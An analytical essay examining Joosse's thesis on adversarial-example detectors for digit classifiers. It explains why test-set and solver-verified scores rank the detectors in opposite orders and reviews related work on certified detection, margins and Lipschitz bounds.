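Joosse's base classifier had an error within 0.002 of each of the 200 images, which is surprising for a digit classifier. In Le and Cao's experiment, an average of 81.6% of images provably had no error within 0.006, three times the distance. Their networks were more accurate than Joosse's, but a network with almost the same accuracy as Joosse's was also far more robust. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, trained this network, which had three hidden layers of 30 units and an accuracy of 95.82%. On ten images that it labelled correctly, they proved that it made no error within an average distance of 0.0227.

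Carlini, Katz and colleagues reported something similar in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used a small MNIST network with 24 units in each hidden layer and searched for the nearest image that it would give a particular wrong label. The average distance in the 38 searches that finished was 0.038, which is 19 times Joosse's radius, though the nearest image with any wrong label would often be closer. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that the team behind the verification tool VeriNet also proposed radii of 0.03 and 0.05 for a set of fully connected MNIST networks.

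Joosse doesn't explain why this classifier is so much more fragile. The added noise may be part of the reason. A mistake in the set-up is also possible, and anyone with the trained networks could check for one by running them on the altered images the solver found.

Joosse chose a radius of 0.002 partly because many images already had a classifier error within that distance. If the classifier had been as robust as the one Liu and colleagues trained, most images would probably have had no error within 0.002. All nine detectors would then have had verified miss scores near zero, even if they flagged nothing, and comparing them would have required a larger radius.

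### The closest thing to a replication

Nobody appears to have repeated Joosse's experiment, with the same detectors or with others. The nearest parallel is an earlier study of a different kind of detector, *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020). Its detectors are meant to catch images that don't belong to any of a classifier's categories, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. They flag an image if the classifier's confidence is low, so an attacker succeeds by altering the picture until the classifier is confident that it shows a digit.

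Each detector has three AUC scores. The ordinary AUC uses unaltered images. The adversarial AUC uses the highest confidence that the attacks could produce within the radius. The guaranteed AUC uses a proven upper limit on that confidence, so no attack within the radius can push the detector's AUC below this score.

Many detectors with excellent ordinary AUCs had no guarantee. When the normal images were digits and the foreign ones were pictures of clothing, six methods had ordinary AUCs between 98% and 100% but guaranteed AUCs of 0%.

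A guaranteed AUC of 0% is weaker evidence of failure than Joosse's 200 out of 200, because Joosse's solver had to produce an image for every failure it reported. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a fast method that only computes an upper bound on the confidence, and this bound may be far above the true maximum. One of the six methods had an adversarial AUC of 98.4%, so its worst case could lie anywhere between 0% and 98.4%.

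Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained eight versions of their own detector, varying the share of foreign training images for which they sought a guarantee. The table gives the ordinary and guaranteed AUCs of five versions on two tasks. In one, the classifier sorts digits and the foreign images show clothing. In the other, it sorts CIFAR-10 photographs and the foreign images come from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories.

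| Share with guarantee training | Digits: ordinary | Digits: guaranteed | Photographs: ordinary | Photographs: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 42.0% | 88.6% | 34.9% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 55.5% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 73.9% | 80.3% | 50.8% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% | 54.2% |

On the photographs, ranking all eight versions by ordinary AUC gives the exact reverse of their ranking by guaranteed AUC. On the digits, however, the version with the best guarantee also has the best ordinary AUC. So a reversal like Joosse's can occur with another kind of detector, but whether it does depends on the task. Bitterwolf and colleagues think the reversal occurred on the photographs because some of the "foreign" training images showed things from CIFAR-10's own categories.

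More recent papers on certified detectors report proofs alongside ordinary rates. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) defines the certified share as the proportion of successful attacks that the detector rejects and provably had to reject. This share depends on which attacks the experimenter ran, unlike Joosse's scores.

### Joosse's explanation

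Joosse attributes the reversal to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of other cases. On this account, the detectors that did best on the test set had learned to recognise adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, and had become worse at recognising other kinds.

Joosse adds that detectors with more parameters may be more prone to overfitting. The nine detectors fit this pattern. The three smallest, with 11, 33 and 132 parameters, had the fewest verified misses. The two largest, with 7,872 and 26,242, had an undetected error near every image.

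Joosse takes the positive correlation for false alarms as a sign that even an overfitted detector does not flag many more harmless images. Info Support, the company that hosted the project, gives the same account in a summary for general readers and concludes that the detectors did not overfit to normal images.

Joosse therefore recommends training detectors on a variety of attacks, keeping them fairly small, and using the verified miss score to check for overfitting. Joosse also proposes training the detectors on several stronger attacks to see whether their verified scores improve, which would help test the explanation.

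## Why the two kinds of score disagree

Overfitting could explain the reversal in Joosse's results, but the ranking of two detectors can also reverse without it. Suppose an image has a single pixel with a clean value of 0.50. The base classifier labels the image correctly when the value is below 0.53 and wrongly otherwise. Detector 1 flags every value of 0.58 or more, and detector 2 flags every value from 0.52 to 0.59. An experimenter tests both with an attack that adds 0.10 to the pixel's value.

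The attack produces the value 0.60, which the classifier misclassifies. Detector 1 flags it and detector 2 doesn't, so detector 1 scores better on the test set. A solver with a radius of 0.05 checks every value from 0.45 to 0.55. Within that range, the classifier misclassifies the values from 0.53 to 0.55. Detector 2 flags all of these values and detector 1 flags none, so detector 2 scores better on verified misses.

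| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that adds 0.10 | Caught | Missed |
| Undetected errors within 0.05 | From 0.53 to 0.55 | None |
| False alarms within 0.05 | None | From 0.52 to just below 0.53 |
| Undetected errors within 0.10 | From 0.53 to just below 0.58 | Just above 0.59 to 0.60 |

The two scores rank the detectors in opposite orders because the attack tests only the value 0.60, while the solver tests values no higher than 0.55. The detectors weren't trained, so they can't have overfitted. At a radius of 0.10, both detectors have undetected errors, and the verified miss score can't distinguish between them.

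### A successful attack sets a minimum

If an attack moves a clean image by at most ε and produces an undetected error, then that image has an undetected error within ε and counts as a verified miss. Let S be the share of clean inputs that the attack turns into undetected errors, and let M(ε) be the verified miss score on the same inputs. Then

S ≤ M(ε)

The same holds for several attacks together if they all stay within the radius and S is the share of inputs on which at least one of them succeeds.

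S differs from the miss rate, which usually counts only attacks that fooled the classifier. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 10 of 100 images and the detector misses five of those 10. The miss rate is 50%, but S is 5%, and the verified miss score could also be as low as 5%. The difference hardly matters for Joosse's test set, because the attack fooled the classifier on nearly every image it had labelled correctly.

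Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared attacks with proofs on classifiers without a detector. Their solver gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and it can rule out many of these on/off cases early. They also ran PGD, an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient, at the same radius. The table shows their results for four digit classifiers of the same design, each trained to resist changes up to the radius in its row. The percentages include images the classifier got wrong before any change.

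| Radius | PGD finds an error | Solver finds an error | Share of these errors that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

PGD never did better than the solver, as the inequality requires. It was most likely to miss an error on images whose nearest error was just inside the radius.

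The inequality doesn't determine how two detectors rank. An attack might succeed on 10% of images against one detector and 20% against another, while their verified miss scores are 90% and 20%. Both pairs satisfy the inequality, but the detectors rank in opposite orders on the two scores.

A strong attack can rank networks in nearly the same order as the solver when both use the same radius. Tjeng and colleagues tested five digit classifiers at a radius of 0.1, and the two rankings might differ in the order of only one pair. PGD found errors on 4.10% of images for the first network in that pair and 4.11% for the second. The solver gave an exact error rate of 4.38% for the second, but some of its queries on the first timed out, so the first network's true rate could be anywhere from 4.21% to 7.21%.

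The inequality does not apply to attacks larger than the solver's radius. In the one-pixel example, the attack gets past detector 2 even though detector 2 has no undetected error within 0.05.

### A false-alarm count that doesn't fit

Similarly, the verified false-alarm score can't be lower than the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly but the detector flags, measured on the same inputs. An unaltered image is at distance zero from itself, so each of these inputs counts as a verified false alarm at every radius.

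Joosse measured the two on different samples, so small violations could be due to chance. Eight of the nine detectors have at least as many verified false alarms as their test-set counts predict. The exception, the support vector machine (SVM) that reads class scores, flagged 3,831 clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly, out of 10,000 test images in all. A random sample of 200 should contain about 77 such images, give or take 7, but the solver reported only 38 images with a false alarm within 0.002.

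The chance of drawing such an unusual sample is far below one in a million. More likely, the test-set count and the solver's count came from slightly different set-ups, such as two trained copies of the SVM, but the thesis doesn't give enough detail to tell. Joosse calls this detector an outlier without noting that its two counts conflict. Its verified miss count may also be unreliable. Leaving the detector out would make the reversal for misses more consistent, because it is the only detector whose verified misses rise as accuracy falls.

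### Attacks fifty times the solver's radius

Joosse's attacks changed pixels by 0.1, but the solver searched only within 0.002 of each original image, so its search did not reach the attacked version of any image in the test set. The two measures therefore evaluate the same detectors on different inputs, as in the one-pixel example.

Suppose a detector gives a clean image a suspicion score of 0 and the same image a score of 1 after an attack of size 0.1. A sensible threshold would be about 0.5. If the score rises in proportion to the size of the attack, an attack of size 0.002 in the same direction gives a score of 0.02, and the detector does not flag it. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would flag many clean images whose scores are slightly above average.

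A detector that separates clean images from large attacks very well will usually pass everything within 0.002 of a clean image. Joosse's classifier had an error within that distance of every image checked, so every image that such a detector passes by a wide margin counts as a verified miss. A detector can catch errors this close mainly around images that it already flags or nearly flags.

If this explanation is right, detectors that flag more clean images should have fewer verified misses, and Joosse's nine detectors fit that pattern. The rank correlation between their test-set false alarms and verified misses is −0.98, calculated here from the published counts. The correlation between missed attacks and verified misses is slightly weaker, at −0.92, but nine detectors are too few to establish that the two correlations differ.

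Metzen and colleagues also found that detection depends on the size of the alteration. They trained detectors on attacks of one size and tested them on the same attacks at other sizes. Detectors trained on large alterations generally did badly on small ones, while those trained on small alterations did reasonably well on large ones. The sizes they compared on CIFAR-10 differed by at most a factor of four, compared with fifty in Joosse's experiment.

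The one exception among Metzen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs was a detector that did no better than guessing after training on the smallest alterations from an iterative attack with a Euclidean limit. A detector trained on alterations three times as large classified 78% of images correctly in a test with the smallest ones. The researchers concluded that the small alterations were detectable but hard to train on directly.

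Yun and colleagues varied the size of the alteration from 0.01 to 0.10 for four attacks on CIFAR-10. Their detector combines two tests of how consistent the classifier's layers are, and its AUC generally rose with the size of the alteration. As the size changed, one test often got worse while the other improved, so size can also affect how much each part of a detector contributes.

Even when a solver produces all the scores, the choice of radius can reverse a ranking. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues tested twelve networks that classify digits and have no detectors. For each network, they measured how far each of about 100 training images was from the nearest error. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of the images it labelled correctly and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first fell to 49% and the second to 66%. Choosing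 between these two networks would therefore require knowing how large the attacks will be.

The difference in size explains how a detector can catch nearly every attack in the test set and still have so many verified misses, but raising Joosse's radius to 0.1 would not improve the verified miss scores of the two most accurate detectors. The undetected errors that the solver found would also lie within the larger radius, so both detectors would still have undetected errors near all 200 images. The other seven could at worst match them.

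### What the scores would be without a detector

A detector can't create errors by the base classifier. It can only flag them or let them pass. If R(ε) is the share of clean inputs with any classifier error within ε, flagged or not, then

M(ε) ≤ R(ε)

The verified miss score equals R(ε) when there is no detector. Any useful detector has to bring it below that level, so the score is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports R(ε). A score of 10% would be excellent if the classifier alone had errors near every input, but if it had errors near only 10% of inputs, the detector would have achieved nothing by this measure.

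For Joosse's 200 images, R(0.002) is 100%. The table compares two of the nine detectors with two programs that don't use the image.

| Program | Verified misses | Verified false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 200 | 0 |
| Larger network that reads pixels | 200 | 0 |
| SVM that reads hidden activations | 116 | 95 |
| Flags everything | 0 | About 191 or more |

The last figure follows from the classifier's accuracy. The classifier labels about 191 of 200 images correctly, and a program that flags every image raises a false alarm on each correctly labeled one.

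The most accurate detector scores the same as no detector, but it might still flag some or even most of the errors near an image, because one undetected error is enough for a verified miss. A count of 200 is the worst possible result, and a detector that had learned nothing could have the same count, so it can't show that training on one attack made this detector worse at catching others.

The verified false-alarm score covers images that someone has altered but the classifier still labels correctly. Joosse's test set had none of these, only unaltered images and successful attacks.

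Counting false alarms on slightly altered copies of clean images can make a large difference. The SVM that reads pixels flagged 9.6% of clean test images, but for 24.5% of the images it checked, the solver found a false alarm within a distance of 0.002. For many images, the detector passes the original and flags a nearly identical copy. The 24.5% figure is not a forecast of the false-alarm rate on slightly noisy scans, because the solver searches for the worst copy and random noise would seldom produce it.

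Tramèr calculated an upper limit on robust risk from published rates, and it shows the same gap between one attack and the worst case. The most accurate of Joosse's detectors had no false alarms and missed 2 of 9,540 attacks, or 0.02%. The classifier's ordinary error was 4.3%. Adding these rates gives a robust risk with detection of at most about 4.3%, so the system should be robust on at least 95.7% of images.

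The solver found the detector robust on none of the 200 inputs it checked, even at a fiftieth of the attack's size, so the true share of inputs on which the detector is robust is unlikely to be above 1.5%. The calculation is wrong because it uses 0.02%, the miss rate for a single attack, where the limit requires a worst-case miss rate.

Tramèr's comparison with known classifiers would not have revealed the problem. If the system were robust on 95.7% of images at 0.1, a slow classifier with the same robust accuracy at 0.05 would have to exist. That would not have been surprising, because Tjeng and colleagues had already proved a robust accuracy of about 97% for a digit classifier at 0.1.

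### How plausible is so fragile a classifier?

All of this depends on Joosse's classifier having an error within 0.002 of every image. The classifier labelled about 96% of the noisy test images correctly, so those images must also be within 0.002 of an error. The following check, which is not from Joosse's thesis, uses a simpler model to calculate how often both could be true of an image.

Suppose a linear model with two classes computes a score s = w·x + b, where x is the list of 784 pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The model classifies x correctly when s is positive.

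1. Joosse added a random amount between 0 and 0.2 to every pixel. The standard deviation of such noise is 0.2/√12, or 0.058. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the standard deviation of its effect on the score is 0.058 × ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ = √(Σ wᵢ²).
2. Changing every pixel by up to 0.002 shifts the score by at most 0.002 × Σ|wᵢ|. For 784 weights, Σ|wᵢ| is never more than √784 × ‖w‖₂, or 28 × ‖w‖₂. The largest possible shift is therefore 0.056 × ‖w‖₂.
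3. Dividing 0.056 by 0.058 gives 0.97. A change within Joosse's radius can shift the score by at most about one standard deviation of the noise that is already there.
4. A noisy digit is correct but within 0.002 of an error only if its score is above zero by no more than that shift. Because the noise adds up over many pixels, the score of a given digit follows roughly a normal distribution. An interval 0.97 standard deviations wide contains at most 37% of a normal distribution.

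At most about 37% of noise draws can therefore leave a digit correctly labelled but that close to an error. This limit applies to each digit, so it also applies to the average over all digits, whereas Joosse's result requires about 96%.

The 37% limit can be reached only if the interval sits in the middle of the distribution, which would put 31% of the noisy images on the wrong side of the boundary. If the model must also classify 95.7% of noisy images correctly, the limit falls to about 18%.

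The real classifier is nonlinear and has ten classes, so an image can be close to any of nine boundaries. If we treat it as linear and assume that no noisy image is on the wrong side of more than one boundary, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 43%. If some noisy images are on the wrong side of several boundaries, the limit could be higher still.

The curved boundaries of a neural network matter more. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied how errors in random noise relate to adversarial examples. In a linear model, if a share μ of noisy copies of an image is misclassified, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel, the Euclidean distance from the image to the nearest error is

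d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal distribution with a share μ below it. It is negative when μ is below one half, so d is positive. For example, if 1% of copies are misclassified at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a colour image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues compared this formula with results for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the results were close to the linear prediction. The fit was worst for a network trained on adversarial examples, whose errors tended to be farther from the images than predicted. These results therefore give no reason to expect errors much closer than the linear model predicts.

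But closer errors are possible. Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normal distributions. It implies that among all models with the same error rate in noise, a model with a flat boundary has its errors farthest from a typical noisy image. The linear calculation is therefore a best case, and a network whose errors are scattered in thin slivers could have an error near every image while still being right 96% of the time. For one ImageNet photograph, the errors in noise for a particular wrong class implied a nearest error at a distance of 0.246, but an attack that could produce any wrong class found one at 0.024.

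Measurements of ordinary digit classifiers make Joosse's result look more unusual. Bosman and colleagues tested twelve networks that are common in verification research and had not been trained to resist attacks. They took the first 100 test images and, for each one a network labelled correctly, searched for the largest radius at which a solver could prove that the network made no error. They tried radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002.

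| Networks | Accuracy on test images | Average safe radius | Smallest safe radius for any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate of the twelve | 75.7% | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Most accurate of the twelve | 99.6% | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| All twelve | 75.7% to 99.6% | 0.027 to 0.068 | 0.001 to 0.011 |

The average safe radii are 13 to 34 times Joosse's radius. In ten of the twelve networks, every image tested was provably safe within a radius of 0.003, so none had an error within 0.002. Low accuracy doesn't explain the difference either, since the network that classified only 75.7% of test images correctly still had an average safe radius of 0.027.

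One obvious difference between the experiments is that Joosse added noise, whereas Bosman and colleagues used ordinary digits. But Ford and colleagues found that training with random noise moved errors farther from clean images on average. They used a different kind of noise and larger networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The linear calculation and the twelve networks make Joosse's result surprising enough that somebody should repeat it before relying on the nine verified scores, though they don't prove that anything is wrong with it. A quick first step would be to run the fast gradient sign method at 0.002 on the classifier alone. Few ReLUs will switch on or off within such a small radius, so the network should behave almost like a linear model there, and in a two-class linear model this attack finds the largest possible shift. If nearly every image has an error that close, the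 attack should find many of those errors.

### Overfitting and how to test for it

Joosse claims that the study's best detectors overfitted to one attack method. They still did well on thousands of test images they had never seen, so they didn't overfit in the usual sense of doing badly on new examples of the same kind.

A detector can be less accurate against attacks it was not trained on. Metzen and colleagues trained a detector to recognise images altered by the fast gradient sign method, using ten categories of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 89% against the same method and 84% against an iterative attack that also limits the largest change to any pixel. Against the Euclidean version of DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest class boundary, its accuracy was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepFool tries to make the smallest change that alters the label,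 so the alterations may have differed in size as well as in method.

But training on one method doesn't always have this effect. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained only on the fast gradient sign method that averaged 99.80% accuracy against other gradient-based attacks. It did less well against TIPIM, which makes a rather different kind of alteration, with a macro-F1 score of 84.4%. Macro-F1 combines precision with the share of each group correctly identified.

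Joosse also points out that the larger detectors had more verified misses. Either overfitting or the difference in size could explain this, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. A larger network can separate clean images from large attacks better, so it raises fewer false alarms and passes more of the points close to clean images.

I think the difference in size and the fragility of the classifier are enough to produce the reversal. Overfitting to the attack method may also have contributed, but Joosse's results can be explained without it. Joosse proposes training on several stronger attacks as a follow-up, but this would not show whether overfitting contributed unless the attacks were all the same size. Stronger attacks often succeed with smaller changes, so an improvement could come from either the new methods or the smaller sizes.

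A better experiment would vary the method and the size separately. Suppose the experimenter trains a detector on the fast gradient sign method at 0.1, as Joosse did, and then tests it on four sets of attacks. Each explanation, taken alone, predicts different results:

| Test attacks | If only the method matters | If only the size matters |
|---|---|---|
| Same method at 0.1 | Mostly caught | Mostly caught |
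| Other methods at 0.1 | Mostly missed | Mostly caught |
| Same method at 0.02 | Mostly caught | Mostly missed |
| Other methods at 0.02 | Mostly missed | Mostly missed |

The second and third rows would distinguish between the explanations, and neither row requires a solver. More than one factor might contribute, in which case the miss rates would show how much each one does.

The smaller attacks in this design are 0.02 because Joosse's noise would hide much smaller ones from some detectors. The earlier calculation for a linear classifier also applies to a linear detector that reads pixels. An alteration of 0.002 can move this detector's score by at most 0.97 standard deviations of the noise, so at a false-alarm rate of 5% the detector could catch no more than about 25% of such attacks, even if it were trained on them. An alteration of 0.02 can move the score ten times as far. Joosse's attacks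 of 0.1 could move it by up to 48 standard deviations, which is one reason they were easy to catch.

The experimenter would then compute the verified scores at the same radii, 0.02 and 0.1, for detectors trained on one method and on several, with training attacks of both sizes. If using more methods lowers the verified miss score at a given size, the original detectors had overfitted to the method. If only the smaller training attacks lower it, the cause was the attack size. For each radius, the experimenter should also report how many images have a classifier error when no detector is used. Without that figure, a reader couldn't tell whether the detector catches errors or the classifier makes few of them. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether the differences are larger than chance variation.

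Joosse's solver took longer as the radius grew, but a radius of 0.1 is probably practical with other programs. At that radius, Tjeng and colleagues averaged 3.7 seconds per image for a digit classifier with 400 ReLUs and 312 seconds for one with 500. Both classifiers had been trained to resist attacks, which usually makes proofs easier, but Joosse's largest combination of classifier and detector has only 96 ReLUs.

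## What a guaranteed detection rate costs in false alarms

A certified detector provably flags every adversarial example within a stated radius, so its detection rate there is 100% for any attack. A program that flags every input also meets this definition. Since two detectors certified for the same radius both catch every attack within it, the difference between them there is how often they raise false alarms.

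The 2017 method of flagging every input without a robustness certificate produces such a detector. One of the digit classifiers in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* provably makes errors on fewer than 5.8% of test images under any change of less than 0.1 per pixel, about the size of Joosse's attacks. A detector built on this classifier passes any image whose answer is provably correct under all such changes, because the answer is then also provably constant. It would therefore flag fewer than 5.8% of clean test digits. The false-alarm rate is usually much higher for photographs.

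### Why an adversarial example has a small margin

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues build certified detectors from two quantities in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. The margin q(x) is the classifier's highest class score for an input x minus its second-highest. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the scores can change. If f(x) is the list of class scores, then for any two inputs

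‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Suppose the classifier labels a clean image x as y, and an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε to a point x̂ that the classifier gives a different label j.

1. On the clean image, the score for y is ahead of the score for j by at least q(x).
2. On the altered image, the score for j is ahead of the score for y by at least q(x̂).
3. The attack has therefore shifted the difference between these two scores by at least q(x) + q(x̂).
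4. The whole list of scores can move by at most Lε. If two of the scores change by a and b, their difference changes by |a − b|, which is never more than √2 · √(a² + b²), so it changes by at most √2 · Lε.

Together these steps give

q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ cLε

with c = √2. For the largest-pixel distance, c is 2. A margin is never negative, so an adversarial example within the radius can't have a margin above cLε. The detector flags every input whose margin is at most cLε.

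For example, if L is 1 and ε is 0.3, the threshold is 0.424. A clean image that scores 0.9 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and less for everything else has a margin of 0.7. No attack within the radius can change its label, and the detector passes it. If the top two scores are 0.6 and 0.3 instead, the margin is 0.3. An attack might change this label, but the altered image would then have a margin of at most 0.424 − 0.3 = 0.124, so the detector would flag it. The detector also flags the clean image, because 0.3 is below the threshold. This false alarm is hard to avoid because the detector's only input is the image being checked, which doesn't include the margin of the original.

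### A false-alarm rate that is also a robustness score

The same inequality gives the standard certificate for a classifier. If q(x) is greater than cLε, no point within ε of x can have a different label, because its margin would have to be negative. The detector passes exactly the clean inputs that have this certificate and flags the rest, so

false-alarm rate = 1 − share of clean inputs certified robust at ε

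This identity follows easily from the inequality, though Zhang and colleagues don't state it. For this kind of detector, a rate from the confusion matrix and a formal robustness score are the same number. An experimenter can measure it by counting either the flags on clean images or the certificates, without running an attack.

An image without a certificate may still be robust, because L describes the steepest change in the scores anywhere, and they may change much more slowly near that image. The false-alarm rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of clean images with a differently labelled point within ε. A solver could reduce the rate to exactly that share, but an operator would have to run it on every incoming image.

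Even with a 100% detection rate, the verified miss score can be as high as the classifier's ordinary error. The guarantee covers only changes of label, so if the classifier confidently mislabels a clean image, the detector may let the error through.

### False alarms with a full guarantee

For most networks nobody knows a useful value of L, but some designs fix it in advance. SortNet is a classifier built so that L is 1, and Zhang and colleagues used it to test the full guarantee on CIFAR-10. They compared their rule with two others that flag an input if its certified radius is less than ε. One uses the radius certified by SortNet, and the other uses the radius certified by CRM, a classifier trained to have large margins and a small L. All three rules detected every attack in the test. The table gives their false-alarm rates.

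| Euclidean radius | Margin rule on SortNet | SortNet's certified radius | CRM's certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

An alteration of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.009, or about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255. To guarantee that it detects changes this small, a detector has to reject more than half of all clean images.

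The first two columns of results should be identical, because SortNet's certified radius is its margin divided by cL, which makes "radius below ε" and "margin below cLε" the same test. The columns differ, and the paper doesn't explain why. One rule may have used c = √2 and the other c = 2, which would explain much of the difference, but then the lower rates come with a guarantee only if √2 is valid for SortNet. For now, the false-alarm rate at a radius of 0.3 could be 31.5% or 59%. The rates of 35% to 41% at 0.5 come from two approximate detectors that don't have the full guarantee, although the paper's discussion describes these rates as fully certified.

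A certificate must also apply to the classifier under attack. Randomised smoothing takes a vote of a base classifier's answers on noisy copies of an image, and its certificates cover only the result of that vote. When Zhang and colleagues flagged every image whose smoothing certificate was smaller than 0.1, they caught 53.0% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network and flagged 60.2% of clean images, probably because the attacks had changed the base classifier's answer, which the certificates don't cover.

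### Halving the threshold

Many of the false alarms come from protecting images that the system would reject anyway. Suppose the designer lowers the threshold to cLε/2, a variation that Zhang and colleagues don't test. Every clean image that passes is still protected within the full radius ε. Its margin is above cLε/2, so by the inequality, any adversarial example made from it within that radius has a margin below cLε/2, and the detector flags it. This is the margin version of Tramèr's construction, which builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at half the radius.

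In the earlier example, the threshold falls from 0.424 to 0.212. The detector now passes the clean image, whose margin is 0.3, and still flags every attack on it, since the attacks have margins of at most 0.124.

Based on the margin rule's published figures for SortNet, the lower threshold would reduce the false-alarm rate for protection at a radius of 1.0 from 95.0% to 58.5%. The guarantee would be weaker for clean images that the detector rejects. An attack could raise the margin of such an image from 0.1 to as much as 0.324, which is enough to pass the lower threshold. An attacker who can choose the original image could start with one like this. Robust risk with detection already counts a rejected clean image as a failure, so the lower threshold is never worse by that measure.

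### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues replace L with an estimate made separately for each input. Given an input z, the simpler of their two detectors runs an attack of up to ten steps within ε of z, ending at a point z′. It then estimates

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (cε)

and flags z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ cL′ε. Here q(z′) is the margin of the class that the classifier picked for z, so it is negative if another class is ahead at z′. Substituting the estimate into the test gives q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), which is true exactly when q(z′) ≤ 0. The Lipschitz constant has cancelled out. The detector attacks each input briefly and flags it if the label changes, although the paper doesn't present it this way.

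A perfect search would detect every adversarial example, because the original image lies within ε of it and has a different label. A search that takes only ten gradient steps may not find the original or any other such point, so it doesn't guarantee detection.

The detector's false-alarm rate is the share of clean images on which a short attack succeeds, so it is a lower limit on the share that have a differently labelled point nearby. On SortNet at a radius of 0.3, the detector flagged 21.3% of clean images, while the fully certified margin rule flagged 31.5%. If both figures are sound and describe the same images, an ideal solver's rate would lie between them. At a radius of 1.0, the range widens to between 59.0% and 95.0%.

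The second detector also moves from the input towards a nearby point with a larger margin and uses that point in its estimate. It produced the paper's best result on ImageNet, with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Zhang and colleagues compared it with A²D, which measures how much more an input must change before its label flips.

| Euclidean radius | Second detector: detection | Second detector: false alarms | A²D: detection | A²D: false alarms |
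|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 3.6% | 89.5% | 11.2% |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 93.1% | 11.2% |

The 100% in the first row is a measured detection rate, like A²D's 89.5%, and is not guaranteed by a proof. The second detector does better than A²D on both rates at the two smaller radii, but at the larger ones it catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. The radii are very small for images of this size. A typical input to such a network has about 150,000 colour values, and an alteration of length 0.1 spread evenly over them changes each by about a fifteenth of a brightness step. If attacks are rare, nearly all flags would be false even at a false-alarm rate of 3.6%.

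On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the second detector flagged 29.9% of clean images at a radius of 0.1 and 93.6% at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues then trained the network on attacks with a Euclidean radius of 0.5, which tends to leave images farther from the boundaries between classes. The false-alarm rates fell to 7.6% and 32.2%. Detection fell from 100% to 99.2% at the smaller radius and 99.6% at the larger one. Training of this kind often makes a classifier less accurate on clean images, which the false-alarm rate doesn't measure.

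A version for the largest-pixel distance was less practical. At a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, it detected every attack on the standard network but also flagged 90.5% of clean images.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) showed in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that if a classifier in a two-class problem becomes more robust by declining to answer, its ordinary performance must get worse, whichever inputs it declines. Training a better classifier can reduce this drop in performance, as it did on CIFAR-10.

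### A certified share that depends on the attacks

Zhang and colleagues use "cert%" for the share of successful attacks that their detector flags with a certificate. For a clean image x and an attacked version x̂, they calculate the smallest constant that satisfies the margin inequality for this pair. For the simpler detector it is

L* = (q(x) + q(x̂)) / (c · ‖x̂ − x‖)

An attack counts as certified if the detector's estimate L′ is at least L*. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, between 62% and 83% of attacks were certified, depending on the radius and the detector.

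A direct attack can maximize the wrong class's margin, which raises L* and makes the condition harder to meet. At a radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, such an attack cut cert% from 76.4% to 9.0% for the simpler detector and from 75.0% to 8.5% for the second, although both detectors still flagged every attack. A more thorough search for L′ raised the two figures to 98.0% and 77.5%, so cert% can change greatly while the measured detection rate stays at 100%.

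On ImageNet, the direct attack sometimes got past the detectors. At the same radius, the simpler detector caught 87.4% of successful attacks and the second caught 99.0%.

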